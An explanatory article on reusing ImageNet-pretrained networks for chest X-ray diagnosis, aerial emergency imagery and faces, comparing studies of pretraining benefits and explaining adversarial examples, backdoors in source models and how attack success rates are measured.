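# Transfer learning from natural images to medical, aerial and face recognition tasks, and whether security properties carry over

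## What is carried over when an ImageNet model is reused?

In transfer learning, a developer takes a machine learning model trained for one task and retrains it for another. For image classification, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, developers very often start with a public model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They have turned such models into classifiers of chest X-rays, aerial photographs of disasters, and faces. The public model is called the *source model*, and the retrained model is called the *downstream model*.

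People reuse ImageNet models mainly because they lack data. *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017) notes that very few people train a whole image network from scratch, because few have a large enough dataset. Training also takes a lot of computing power. Google's InceptionV3, a 48-layer network, took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors and about 1.28 million labelled images, according to *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018). A hospital with two thousand X-rays can't repeat that, but it can download the trained network. It then also gets whatever else the network learned, most of which nobody at the hospital has examined.

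### ImageNet and the networks trained on it

ImageNet dates from 2009. Its builders scraped pictures from the web and sorted them by the categories of WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns into a hierarchy of concepts. They then paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the named object, without offering them alternative labels, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024). "Trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on a smaller part of the collection, the 2012 benchmark from an annual competition, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. That benchmark has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) recounts the competition's history.

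The classes cover animals, plants, foods, tools and places, but more than a tenth of them are dog breeds. Some labels are systematically wrong. When Kisel and colleagues ran a separate recognition model on the training images labelled "tiger cat" (a striped domestic cat), it classified nearly a quarter of them as tigers.

A network trained on these pictures is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which make up nearly all of the file that a developer downloads. In the early layers, the weights form small filters that slide across the picture and give a high output wherever the patch underneath matches the filter.

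*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports that first-layer filters nearly always become edge detectors or colour blobs, so reliably that researchers who see anything else suspect a software bug. Later layers respond to more complex patterns, and the upper layers respond to objects and parts of objects. The last layer has one output per class, so an ImageNet network ends in 1,000 outputs.

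Edges are as useful in a radiograph as in an everyday photo. *Transfer Learning with Deep Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) for Pneumonia Detection* (2020) examined first-layer outputs on chest X-rays and found that the strongest channel responded to boundaries between light and dark. The final output for an ImageNet class such as "burrito" is no use on an X-ray, so the features stop being general somewhere between the first and last layers.

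Yosinski and colleagues measured how well features from each layer transfer to new classes. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, locked them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half's classes. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly. Copying through layer three reduced accuracy slightly, and copying through layers four to seven reduced it more. The loss came partly from features being too specialised and partly from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during the original training. When the network was split in the middle, newly trained upper layers couldn't recover that fit, even on the original task.

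### Copying, replacing and retraining

The procedure itself is short. Suppose the source model has N layers.

1. Copy the first N−1 layers, weights included, and discard the last one.
2. Add a new last layer with random weights and one output per new class (two, say, for "pneumonia" and "normal").
3. Choose how many of the copied layers to lock.
4. Train everything that is not locked on the new, labelled images.

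Locked layers, or *frozen layers*, keep their weights from the source model unchanged. Wang and colleagues write K for the number of frozen layers in a network of N layers and distinguish three practices. With K = N−1, training changes only the new last layer, and the rest of the network serves as a fixed feature extractor. With K = 0, training may change every layer, which is called *full fine-tuning*. Anything in between freezes the lower layers and retrains the upper ones. Freezing suits small datasets and tasks close to the original, because a network with millions of adjustable weights tends to memorise a small set of training images. Full fine-tuning suits larger datasets and tasks less like the original.

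The saving can be very large. In the VGG-Face network, which Rezaei and Liu (2019) use in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, 4,096 numbers reach the last layer, so a two-class replacement has only 8,192 connection weights to learn. Wang and colleagues retrained the same network to recognise 65 new people from ten pictures each and reached 93.47% accuracy. The same architecture with random starting weights did little better than guessing. (This is a favourable case, since the source model was itself trained on faces.)

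### Source weights plus a change

Training moves weights by small corrections. The program runs a batch of labelled images through the network, measures the error, works out for each weight which direction would reduce that error, and moves the weight a short way in that direction. The length of the step depends on a setting called the learning rate. After thousands of such steps, the corrections to the copied layers add up to a total change, Δ:

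downstream weights = source weights + Δ

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls Δ the "task vector" and computes it by subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones. For the models discussed here, the equation covers only the copied layers, because the new last layer has no counterpart in the source model.

In a frozen layer Δ is zero, so the new model inherits the layer exactly. Wang and colleagues emphasize that each layer receives only the output of the layer below. If two images produce identical numbers at the last frozen layer, the layers above it cannot tell them apart, however long the developer trains them or on what data.

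Under full fine-tuning, Δ can be nonzero everywhere, so how much the new model inherits depends on how large Δ is. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, the official guide from the popular deep-learning library Keras, advises a very low learning rate, which limits Δ by making the pretrained features adapt in small increments. Large networks also seem to need little change. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Transfer Learning from Natural Images* (Matsuo and Takemoto, 2022) cites earlier work on medical imaging as showing that fine-tuned weights stay similar to the originals.

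The other limit, which seems more important for security, is that the corrections come only from errors on the new task's images. If the source model responds strangely to a pattern that appears in none of the X-rays, that response causes no error during training, so no correction is aimed at it. The response might disappear anyway, since the same weights serve many purposes and a correction made for one reason can disrupt something else. But a developer who checks only accuracy on ordinary X-rays cannot tell whether it has.

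Yosinski and colleagues found direct evidence that traces of the source data survive full fine-tuning. When they trained the copied layers along with the new ones, the networks beat those trained on the target classes alone by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Extra training time doesn't explain the gain, because networks retrained for equally long on their own original classes showed no such improvement. They suggest the most likely explanation is that effects of the first dataset lingered through 450,000 further training steps. However, both datasets were halves of ImageNet, and the lingering effect they observed was a beneficial one.

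Fine-tuning can also remove good properties. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only the last layer, on ten datasets that include test images unlike the training images. Full fine-tuning was 2% more accurate on familiar images and 7% less accurate on unfamiliar ones. The paper attributes this to the copied layers changing while the new last layer is still learning, which distorts features that were already good. Training the last layer first and then unfreezing the rest avoided most of the damage. A low error rate on the new task therefore doesn't show how much the model's behavior on other inputs has changed.

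The new last layer determines how an inherited response affects the output. If an attacker trained the source model to output the name of a fish whenever a certain mark appears, an X-ray model built from it has no fish class to output. The internal response to the mark may survive, but which diagnosis it favours depends on weights that did not exist when the attacker trained the source model.

### The properties at issue

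An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. People usually can't see the change. Most methods compute a separate alteration for each picture, but a *universal perturbation* is one fixed, faint pattern that causes errors when added to almost any picture. The weakness can matter outside the laboratory. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes in its taxonomy of attacks a case in which printed eyeglass frames misled face recognition systems.

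Adversarial examples made on one model often work on another. An attacker can therefore build them on their own *surrogate model*, without access to the target's weights. This is usually called "transferability", but *attack transfer* is a clearer name because it can happen without transfer learning. Both are involved when the surrogate is the source model that the target was built from.

Adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that arise from ordinary training, whereas a *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model. It appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a small white square in one corner. In the classic method, which NIST dates to 2017, the attacker stamps the trigger on some of the training images and relabels them as a class of the attacker's choosing. The network learns to associate the trigger with that class. It performs normally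 on images without the trigger, so a routine accuracy test does not expose the backdoor. Triggers can also be everyday objects, such as the sunglasses and earrings that researchers have used against face recognition models.

*Robustness* is the ability to keep giving correct answers on manipulated inputs. Developers usually achieve it through *adversarial training*, in which they generate adversarial examples during training and feed them back to the model with the correct labels. This takes a lot of computation and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer would be glad to inherit robustness from a source model that someone else has already trained this way.

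*Bias* here means systematic errors or skewed predictions that follow from what the training data over- and under-represent. Replacing the last layer removes the mislabelled "tiger cat" output but leaves the features in the earlier layers, which the network learned from a thousand classes, many of them dog breeds.

The remaining property is *data leakage*, where a model reveals something about the images it learned from. NIST distinguishes several kinds. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data, which is damaging if the dataset consists of patients with a rare disease. Data reconstruction recovers the content of training records. Property inference extracts facts about the whole dataset, such as the fraction of people with some sensitive attribute. Transfer learning uses two datasets, and for a hospital the private one is the second, which contains the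 patient images used to adapt the model.

### What an attacker knows or controls

How dangerous this is depends on the attacker's access to the model. With *white-box* access, the attacker knows at least the model's architecture and weights (NIST adds the training data and settings). With *black-box* access, the attacker can at most send in images and see the answers. *Grey-box* access covers the wide range between the two.

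Reusing a public model blurs the distinction between white-box and black-box access, because the downstream model may be secret even though most of what it was built from can be publicly downloaded. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has white-box access to the source model and black-box access to the downstream model. Rezaei and Liu assume an attacker with less information, who knows the source model but has no downstream weights or training data, no sample images from the new classes, and no names for those classes.

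| What the attacker has | How the attacker might get it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The public source model | Downloading it, like anyone else | Preparing adversarial examples on a close relative of the target |
| The downstream weights | Theft, or the developer's own publication of them | White-box adversarial examples and stronger privacy attacks |
| Some of the downstream training data | Contributing images to the dataset | Planting a backdoor during retraining |
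| The source model's own training | Training a model and offering it for download | Planting a backdoor, or another hidden function, before the developer begins |

NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only kind that needs control of both training and test data, since the attacker must train the model to respond to a trigger and later present that trigger to the deployed model. In transfer learning, that training can happen before a hospital receives the model. The hospital's own X-rays can then be clean and correctly labeled, so inspecting them would not reveal the backdoor. NIST calls building models that withstand such supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

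### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure of a backdoor is its *attack success rate*. The tester adds the trigger to the test images and counts how many the model assigns to the attacker's class:

attack success rate = triggered images assigned to the attacker's class ÷ all triggered images

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark suite for backdoor research, defines attack success rate as the share of poisoned images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. The rate therefore depends on which images the tester poisons. If some of them already belong to the target class, the rate is above zero even when the trigger has no effect. The share of images that the model assigns to the target class without any trigger is called the *baseline*.

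The *flip rate* is the share of images from outside the attacker's target class whose prediction the trigger changes to that class. Confusingly, many papers also call this the attack success rate. *BITE* (2022), on backdoors in text classifiers, counts only examples from outside the target class. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) also excludes any image that the model got wrong before the trigger was added, so that it doesn't count ordinary mistakes as successes.

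The distinction hardly matters with 1,000 equally common classes, where the baseline is 0.1%, but it matters a great deal with two. Suppose a model correctly classifies every image in a test set of 100 X-rays showing pneumonia and 100 normal ones, and an attacker wants it to answer "normal".

| Effect of the trigger | Pneumonia images called normal | Normal images called normal | Attack success rate | Flip rate |
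|---|---|---|---|---|
| None whatever | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Changes half the pneumonia images | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 75% | 50% |
| Changes all the pneumonia images | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Makes the answers random | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% |

The success rate is 50% in both the top and bottom rows, although the attack has failed completely in the top row and the trigger has ruined the classifier's performance in the bottom row. Readers who see only the success rate can therefore underestimate or overestimate the harm.

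If the trigger moves no image *out of* the attacker's class, one figure gives the other approximately:

flip rate ≈ (attack success rate − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

A success rate of 85% therefore means a flip rate of 70% when the baseline is 50%, but only 50% when the baseline is 70%. Matsuo and Takemoto, who count every triggered image, report baselines of about 50% for their two-class tasks and about 70% for aerial photographs, most of which show nothing wrong.

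A useful second control is to apply the same trigger to a model retrained from a *clean* source. A white square might cover something important or push any classifier towards one answer, and comparing triggered with untriggered images on the suspect model alone would attribute that effect to the backdoor. Matsuo and Takemoto retrained MobileNet, a small network, on chest X-rays and found a success rate of 50.2% with a backdoored source and 48.5% with a clean one. That is a difference of nine images out of 540, which is no evidence of a working backdoor.

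## How much does ImageNet pretraining help chest X-ray diagnosis?

ImageNet pretraining adds little accuracy when a developer has about 200,000 labelled chest X-rays. It helps more when there are only a few thousand images, and for some small networks. ImageNet is no longer the best starting point for this task, because researchers have published models pretrained on hundreds of thousands of X-rays.

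### How ImageNet models came to read X-rays

Kermany and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Medical Diagnoses and Treatable Diseases by Image-Based Deep Learning*, presented transfer learning as a way to train a diagnostic network with a fraction of the usual data. They focused on eye disease, and their network classified two common causes of blindness from cross-sectional retinal scans about as well as human experts. They also applied the method to pneumonia in children's chest X-rays and released their data and tool for others to build on (Medical Xpress, 2018).

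In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) fine-tuned every layer of seven networks pretrained on ImageNet. They used a balanced set of 1,800 training images from a chest X-ray collection with 1,583 normal images and 4,273 that show pneumonia. The networks' average accuracy on 540 test images was 98.4%.

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) fine-tuned all of DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with a single new output for pneumonia. They used ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Four radiologists then labelled 420 test images. These images had no confirmed diagnosis, so Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each of the five readers (the four radiologists and the network) against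 the labels of the other four.

The F1 score combines the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that are right with the share of pneumonia cases the reader finds. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best radiologist scored 0.442. These scores are all low, which means the readers often disagreed with each other. The radiologists worked without patient histories or side views.

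Neither group reports training the same networks from random weights, so their results show that an ImageNet model can become a working X-ray classifier, but not how much the ImageNet weights contributed.

### Grey images in a colour network

A network pretrained on ImageNet takes three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), but an X-ray has only one, so developers usually copy the grey value into all three channels. They also shrink the image, often to 224 × 224 pixels, and standardise each channel by subtracting its ImageNet mean and dividing by its ImageNet standard deviation. Seelaboyina and Khan (November 2026) still prepared ChestX-ray14 this way in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model*.

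The copying has a simple effect on the first layer. Suppose a filter has weights w for the three colours at some pixel, ImageNet's averages are m and its standard deviations are s. If the grey value is x, that pixel contributes

w₁(x − m₁)/s₁ + w₂(x − m₂)/s₂ + w₃(x − m₃)/s₃ = x(w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + w₃/s₃) − constant

So each colour filter acts as a single grey filter, whose weight is the sum in the last bracket. An edge detector with similar weights for all three colours works as before. A filter that detects contrast between red and green has weights of opposite sign, which largely cancel, so it contributes little until fine-tuning changes it.

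Shrinking X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels probably hurts diagnosis more, since hospitals record them at far higher resolution and some signs of disease are small.

### Random weights as a control

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) asked how useful ImageNet features could be for medical images. An ImageNet photograph usually has one clear subject, whereas a radiologist looks for local changes in texture, such as a white patch in a lung. They trained each network three times from ImageNet weights and three times from random weights. They used about 250,000 photographs of the retina and a public collection, CheXpert, of 223,000 chest X-rays. They tested the standard networks ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, as well as simple networks of four or five layers that were between a third and a twentieth of the standard size.

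They measured performance by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient's image higher than a randomly chosen healthy patient's. Perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5 and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

On chest X-rays, ResNet-50 did slightly better with ImageNet pretraining on two diseases and slightly worse on three. Its average AUC across the five was 0.832 with pretraining and 0.835 without. On the full retina dataset, pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC from 0.964 to 0.967 and didn't appreciably help the small networks. The smallest of these reached an AUC of 0.958 with about 1.1 million parameters, compared with ResNet-50's 23.6 million.

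The gain depended on how many images were available:

| Retina images used for training | ResNet-50, random start | ResNet-50, ImageNet start | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.946 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.933 | 0.948 | 0.015 |
| 50,000 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.001 |
| About 250,000 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.003 |

Raghu and colleagues attribute the gain at 5,000 images largely to the size of ResNet-50, which is too big to train from scratch on so little data. Two networks about a third its size gained only 0.001 and 0.003 from pretraining. The size explanation is only partly convincing. The smaller networks did beat ResNet-50 when all started from random weights (0.936 against 0.922), but ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights scored higher than any of them, so a hospital with 5,000 images would still have done best to use the pretrained ResNet-50.

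ImageNet weights also made training converge faster, and much of the speedup did not depend on what the network had learned about photographs. In one experiment, Raghu and colleagues gave each layer random weights with the same mean and variance as that layer's ImageNet weights. This removed every learned feature and kept only the scale of the weights, yet training still sped up considerably. With 10,000 retina images, these random weights gave an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.933 for ordinary random weights and 0.948 for ImageNet weights, so scale alone accounted for most of the gain in AUC.

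In another experiment, the researchers copied only some of the lower layers and started the rest from random weights. Copying the first layer gave the largest single speed-up in training. Edge filters generated from a mathematical formula worked just as well in that layer as the copied ones.

### How far fine-tuning moves a large network

Raghu and colleagues also measured how much each layer changed during training by comparing its outputs before and after with canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the combinations of two layers' outputs that correlate best and gives a similarity score of at most 1. The lowest layers of ResNet-50 changed much less than those of the small networks.

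ResNet-50's lower layers changed little during training whether the network started from ImageNet weights or random ones, so the small change after pretraining does not show that ImageNet features suit medical images. Raghu and colleagues attribute it to ResNet-50 having far more weights than the task requires, which lets the network fit the data without changing its lower layers much.

Fine-tuning changed the upper layers a lot. Two ResNet-50s fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights with different random seeds had a first-layer similarity of 0.865, compared with 0.647 for two networks trained from different random weights. In the last block of layers, the similarities were 0.313 and 0.276, so little of the shared starting point remained there.

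On this evidence, Matsuo and Takemoto's premise that fine-tuned weights stay similar to the originals is sound for the lower layers of a large network but doubtful for the upper ones. It is also weaker for small networks. Fine-tuning one with about 2.1 million weights erased some of the edge detectors learned from ImageNet.

### Sixteen networks instead of two

In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on CheXpert with 16 ImageNet architectures and reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. ImageNet weights raised AUC by 0.016 on average, and smaller networks tended to gain more. MobileNetV2, the smallest, gained 0.040, ResNet-101 gained 0.013, and InceptionV4 lost 0.002.

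Ke and colleagues also found no benefit for ResNet-50 or Inception-v3, the standard networks that both studies tested, and say they replicated the earlier result. They reached a different conclusion because 12 other architectures did benefit from pretraining.

They also agree that a network's accuracy on ImageNet poorly predicts its accuracy on medical images. Earlier researchers had found a rank correlation of 0.97 or more between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on new tasks that also use everyday photographs. Across Ke and colleagues' 16 pretrained networks, the correlation with X-ray performance was 0.06. Ke and colleagues also removed the last blocks of four pretrained networks and fine-tuned what remained, which made the networks 3.25 times more parameter-efficient on average, with no statistically significant loss in performance. That fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that the useful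 reuse happens in the layers nearest the input.

The real disagreement is about small networks. Pretraining barely helped them on Raghu and colleagues' retina photographs, but in *CheXtransfer* they gained the most. The same paper's chest X-ray results look more like those in *CheXtransfer*, so the two studies are closer than their abstracts suggest. Averaged over the five diseases, ImageNet weights improved Raghu and colleagues' four small networks by between 0.001 and 0.018, while ResNet-50 lost 0.002. This is weak evidence, because results for a single disease often varied by about 0.01 between runs.

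Training time could explain some of the remaining difference. Ke and colleagues trained for only three passes through the data, which favours networks that converge quickly. Raghu and colleagues trained on X-rays for much longer, cutting the learning rate after 30, 60 and 90 passes. But three passes were enough for at least Inception-v3, which reached 0.866 from random weights, level with the best pretrained network in Ke and colleagues' study.

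The 16 networks scored between 0.814 and 0.866 when trained from random weights, and between 0.853 and 0.866 when trained from ImageNet weights. So with a dataset this large, ImageNet pretraining mostly helps networks that train badly from scratch.

### Pretraining on medical images

Medical images might make better pretraining data than ImageNet's photographs, which look so unlike X-rays. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RadImageNet*, built a medical dataset similar in size to ImageNet, with about 1.3 million labelled MRI, ultrasound and CT images but no ordinary X-rays. They reported better results than with ImageNet on eight medical tasks, especially when datasets were small. Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026), in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, describe a later replication that found ImageNet ahead on most of the tasks it examined and the results sensitive to training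 settings.

This approach is limited because experts have to supply the labels. *Self-supervised* pretraining instead gives the network a task that needs no labels. In the DINO family of methods, a network learns to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, trained RAD-DINO this way on 838,000 medical images, without the text of the radiologists' reports. RAD-DINO did better overall than models trained on ten or even a hundred times more data, and it improved with more images, more varied images and higher resolution.

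Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, compared RAD-DINO with natural-image models in October 2026. They trained eight models on 11,894 X-rays from a mostly adult Vietnamese dataset, with five labels such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. They then tested them on adults and, with no further training, on children. These are the AUCs for four of the models:

| Source model | Pretraining data | Adults, only last layer trained | Children, only last layer trained | Adults, full fine-tuning | Children, full fine-tuning |
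|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.884 | 0.664 |
| DINOv2 | Natural images, no labels | 0.834 | 0.572 | 0.847 | 0.711 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays with reports | 0.807 | 0.392 | 0.879 | 0.682 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays, no reports | 0.923 | 0.792 | 0.932 | 0.788 |

RAD-DINO and DINOv2 are the most informative pair, because they have the same architecture and number of weights. RAD-DINO led by 0.089 on adults when only the last layer changed, and full fine-tuning left a lead of 0.084. Retraining every layer on nearly 12,000 X-rays did not make up for what DINOv2 had missed in pretraining. (The two models also differ in details of their pretraining, so X-ray data may not deserve all the credit.)

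Medical pretraining isn't enough by itself. BioViL-T did worse than chance on images of children when only its last layer was trained. Inácio and colleagues point out that it has an older type of architecture than the other pretrained medical models, which may partly explain the result. They also can't attribute every drop in performance to age, because the adult and child images come from different datasets.

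Seelaboyina and Khan tested another X-ray model, EVA-X-S, whose developers hid parts of about 520,000 unlabelled X-rays and trained the network to fill them in. They set it against five ImageNet networks whose predictions they averaged. On the official ChestX-ray14 test set of 25,596 images, the result depended on the training settings:

| Model | AUC with settings chosen for the ImageNet networks | AUC with EVA-X's own settings |
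|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, the best single ImageNet network | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| Five ImageNet networks, averaged | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| EVA-X-S | 0.798 | 0.828 |

EVA-X-S beat five networks that together had ten times as many weights when it was trained with suitable settings, but lost to them by 0.017 with the other training settings. Anyone who had trained every model with those other settings would have concluded that ImageNet pretraining was better.

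EVA-X's settings differ in several ways. For example, each layer takes training steps 0.55 times as large as those of the layer above it, so the steps ten layers down are about 400 times smaller. This keeps the lower layers close to their pretrained state. But Seelaboyina and Khan changed the settings together, so they can't tell which one mattered.

EVA-X-S also had the advantage of being pretrained partly on unlabelled X-rays from ChestX-ray14 itself, though its developers say they left out the test images. A hospital that switches to such a model still builds on weights that an attacker can download.

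These gains are small compared with the improvement still needed. On ChestX-ray14, only about 2% of the test images are labeled pneumonia. One version of the five-network ensemble found 39% of them, and only one in twenty of its pneumonia predictions was correct. An accuracy of 98.4% on a balanced set of children's X-rays is weak evidence of performance under these conditions.

### Bigger natural-image models

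Meta instead trained DINOv3 on a larger set of natural images, 1.7 billion in total. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) froze its layers and trained only a new last layer. They compared it with BiomedCLIP, a medical model trained on pictures and captions from scientific articles. On ChestX-ray14, the largest DINOv3 model they tested scored 0.787 and BiomedCLIP scored 0.777. On a pneumonia dataset of 29,700 X-rays, BiomedCLIP led by 0.883 to 0.871. BiomedCLIP isn't an X-ray specialist, so these near-ties don't suggest that DINOv3 would match RAD-DINO.

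DINOv3 did much worse on other kinds of medical image. On microscope slides of lymph nodes, it detected cancer with an AUC of about 0.84, no better than an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, while a model pretrained on tissue slides scored 0.965. DINOv3 also did very badly at outlining neurons in electron microscope images and tumours in PET scans. Liu and colleagues think it struggled with PET, which records metabolic activity, because it kept responding to anatomical shapes.

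With full fine-tuning, DINOv3 pretraining works slightly better than ImageNet pretraining for adult chest X-rays. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, compared the two on seven datasets with 816,183 X-rays in all. With ConvNeXt, a modern image network, at 512 × 512 pixels, DINOv3 weights raised AUC by 0.001 to 0.009 on all six adult datasets.

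A developer could get more by keeping the images larger. On ChestX-ray14, moving ConvNeXt from 224 to 512 pixels with ordinary ImageNet weights raised its AUC from 0.798 to 0.815, while replacing those weights with DINOv3's at 512 pixels added only another 0.008. Going on to 1,024 pixels rarely helped. (These scores aren't directly comparable with Seelaboyina and Khan's, because the two groups used slightly different sets of 14 labels.)

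### When natural-image pretraining still wins

Pretraining on chest X-rays helps most when the new task also uses chest X-rays, and it can hurt performance on other X-rays. In *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), DenseNet-121 classified dental X-rays with an average F1 score of 0.979 when it started from ImageNet weights and 0.937 when it started from chest X-ray weights. The study attributes the difference to anatomy, field of view and texture.

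Kršul and colleagues also found that ImageNet pretraining gave the best results on most of their tasks. They compared it with random weights and with pretraining on RadImageNet and RadiologyNET, a collection of 1.9 million medical images, more than half of them CT scans. They fine-tuned five architectures on each of three tasks and repeated every run ten times. ImageNet gave the best average result for all five architectures on both 4,083 X-rays of possible bone fractures and 6,000 brain MRI images. RadiologyNET was best for three of the five on the smallest dataset, 944 chest CT images.

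RadImageNet did badly with DenseNet-121, failing in nine out of ten runs on the brain images. Kršul and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, and Seelaboyina and Khan's experience with EVA-X suggests that some medical models might have done better with their own settings. Even so, ImageNet worked reasonably well almost everywhere Kršul and colleagues tried it, which gives a developer without time to search for the right settings a reason to prefer it.

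ImageNet pretraining can also outperform newer natural-image models when the training labels are poor. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels in a set of 15,000 training X-rays. With clean labels, DINOv3 scored 0.903 and ImageNet 0.864. With 40% of the labels corrupted, DINOv3 fell to 0.779 and ImageNet to 0.807. This could matter in practice because software extracts the labels of several large X-ray collections from written reports, though real labelling errors are less random than these.

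A developer who has no labeled chest X-rays yet has to decide which ones an expert should label first. *Rethinking Domain‐Specific Pretraining by Supervised or Self‐Supervised Learning for Chest Radiograph Classification* tested using pretrained models to make this choice. In most of the experiments, models pretrained on chest X-rays were no better for this than models pretrained on ImageNet.

Dataset size alone doesn't determine whether X-ray or ImageNet pretraining works better. X-ray pretraining did better on adult chest X-rays with about 12,000 labelled images and with 78,000, while ImageNet did better on bone X-rays with about 4,000. The type of natural-image pretraining seems to make no difference for children's chest X-rays. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on 7,728 of them and found no significant advantage for DINOv3 over ImageNet. RAD-DINO is probably a better choice for them,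 because it reached 0.79 on children in Inácio and colleagues' test after training on a mostly adult dataset.

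## How are pretrained models used for aerial emergency images and for faces?

A drone over a disaster area may have to classify images on the small computer it carries, and most ImageNet networks are too slow for that, whereas a hospital can run a large X-ray network on a server. Face recognition systems have to recognise people who were not in their training data, so developers usually start with a network trained on millions of faces and rely much less on ImageNet.

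### Spotting disasters from a drone

AIDER, the Aerial Image Dataset for Emergency Response, has five classes: fire or smoke, flood, collapsed building, traffic accident and normal. Kyrkou and Theocharides (2019), in *Deep-Learning-Based Aerial Image Classification for Emergency Response Applications Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, assembled the first version by hand from search engines, YouTube, news sites, other aerial databases and their own drone. It had 2,545 images, 1,200 of them normal. Their *EmergencyNet* (2020) used a larger version with 8,540 images, 5,700 of them normal.

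The dataset is deliberately imbalanced because most of what a patrolling drone films is normal. Its public part has 4,390 normal images and about 500 of each kind of disaster, according to *Enhancing Few-Shot Classification of Benchmark and Disaster Imagery with ABHFA-Net* (2025). A program that labeled every image "normal" would be right on 68% of these images but would never detect a disaster.

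In their 2019 work, Kyrkou and Theocharides handled class imbalance by putting the same number of images from each class into every training batch and by scoring networks on average accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the five classes. A program that always answers "normal" scores only 20% on that measure.

They wanted the drone to do its own processing because disaster areas often have poor connections, which makes it risky to rely on sending video to a ground station. The computer they mounted on their drone, an ODROID-XU4, uses between 10 and 20 watts. They tested three ImageNet networks, freezing the feature layers and training a new classifier on top. They also designed a small network called ERNet and trained it from random weights. These are the results on a desktop processor:

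| Network | Starting weights | Average accuracy | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ImageNet, frozen | 91.9% | 346 ms | 59.3 MB |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet, frozen | 90.2% | 257 ms | 96.4 MB |
| MobileNet | ImageNet, frozen | 88.5% | 48 ms | 13.9 MB |
| ERNet | Random | 90.1% | 19 ms | 0.3 MB |

ERNet was 18 times as fast as VGG16 and used about a two-hundredth of the memory. On the drone's own computer, it classified about nine images per second, and the existing networks classified at most three.

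The differences in accuracy are less certain. The test set held a fifth of the images, including only about 64 of fires and 64 of collapsed buildings. Misclassifying one of these images changes the average accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, so VGG16's lead over ERNet amounts to roughly six images. The comparison also leaves out full fine-tuning of the ImageNet networks and ImageNet pretraining of ERNet, either of which might have improved accuracy. An improvement in ERNet seems quite possible, because the smallest network in Ke and colleagues' chest X-ray study gained the most from pretraining.

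ERNet reduces computation mainly through *separable convolutions*, which MobileNet also uses. An ordinary convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, 128 input channels and 256 output channels has a separate filter for every pair of channels, or 3 × 3 × 128 × 256 = 294,912 weights. A separable layer first applies one 3 × 3 filter to each input channel (1,152 weights) and then mixes the channels at each pixel (128 × 256 = 32,768 weights). Its total is 33,920 weights, almost nine times fewer. This change lowered the accuracy of Kyrkou and Theocharides' baseline design by nearly three points. They recovered the loss by replacing the large final layers with convolutions and adding connections that add each block's input to its output.

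EmergencyNet develops the same approach with *atrous convolutions*, whose filters sample pixels with gaps between them. A 3 × 3 filter with gaps of one pixel covers a 5 × 5 area but still has nine weights. Kyrkou and Theocharides report that EmergencyNet ran up to 20 times faster than existing models and lost less than 1% in accuracy.

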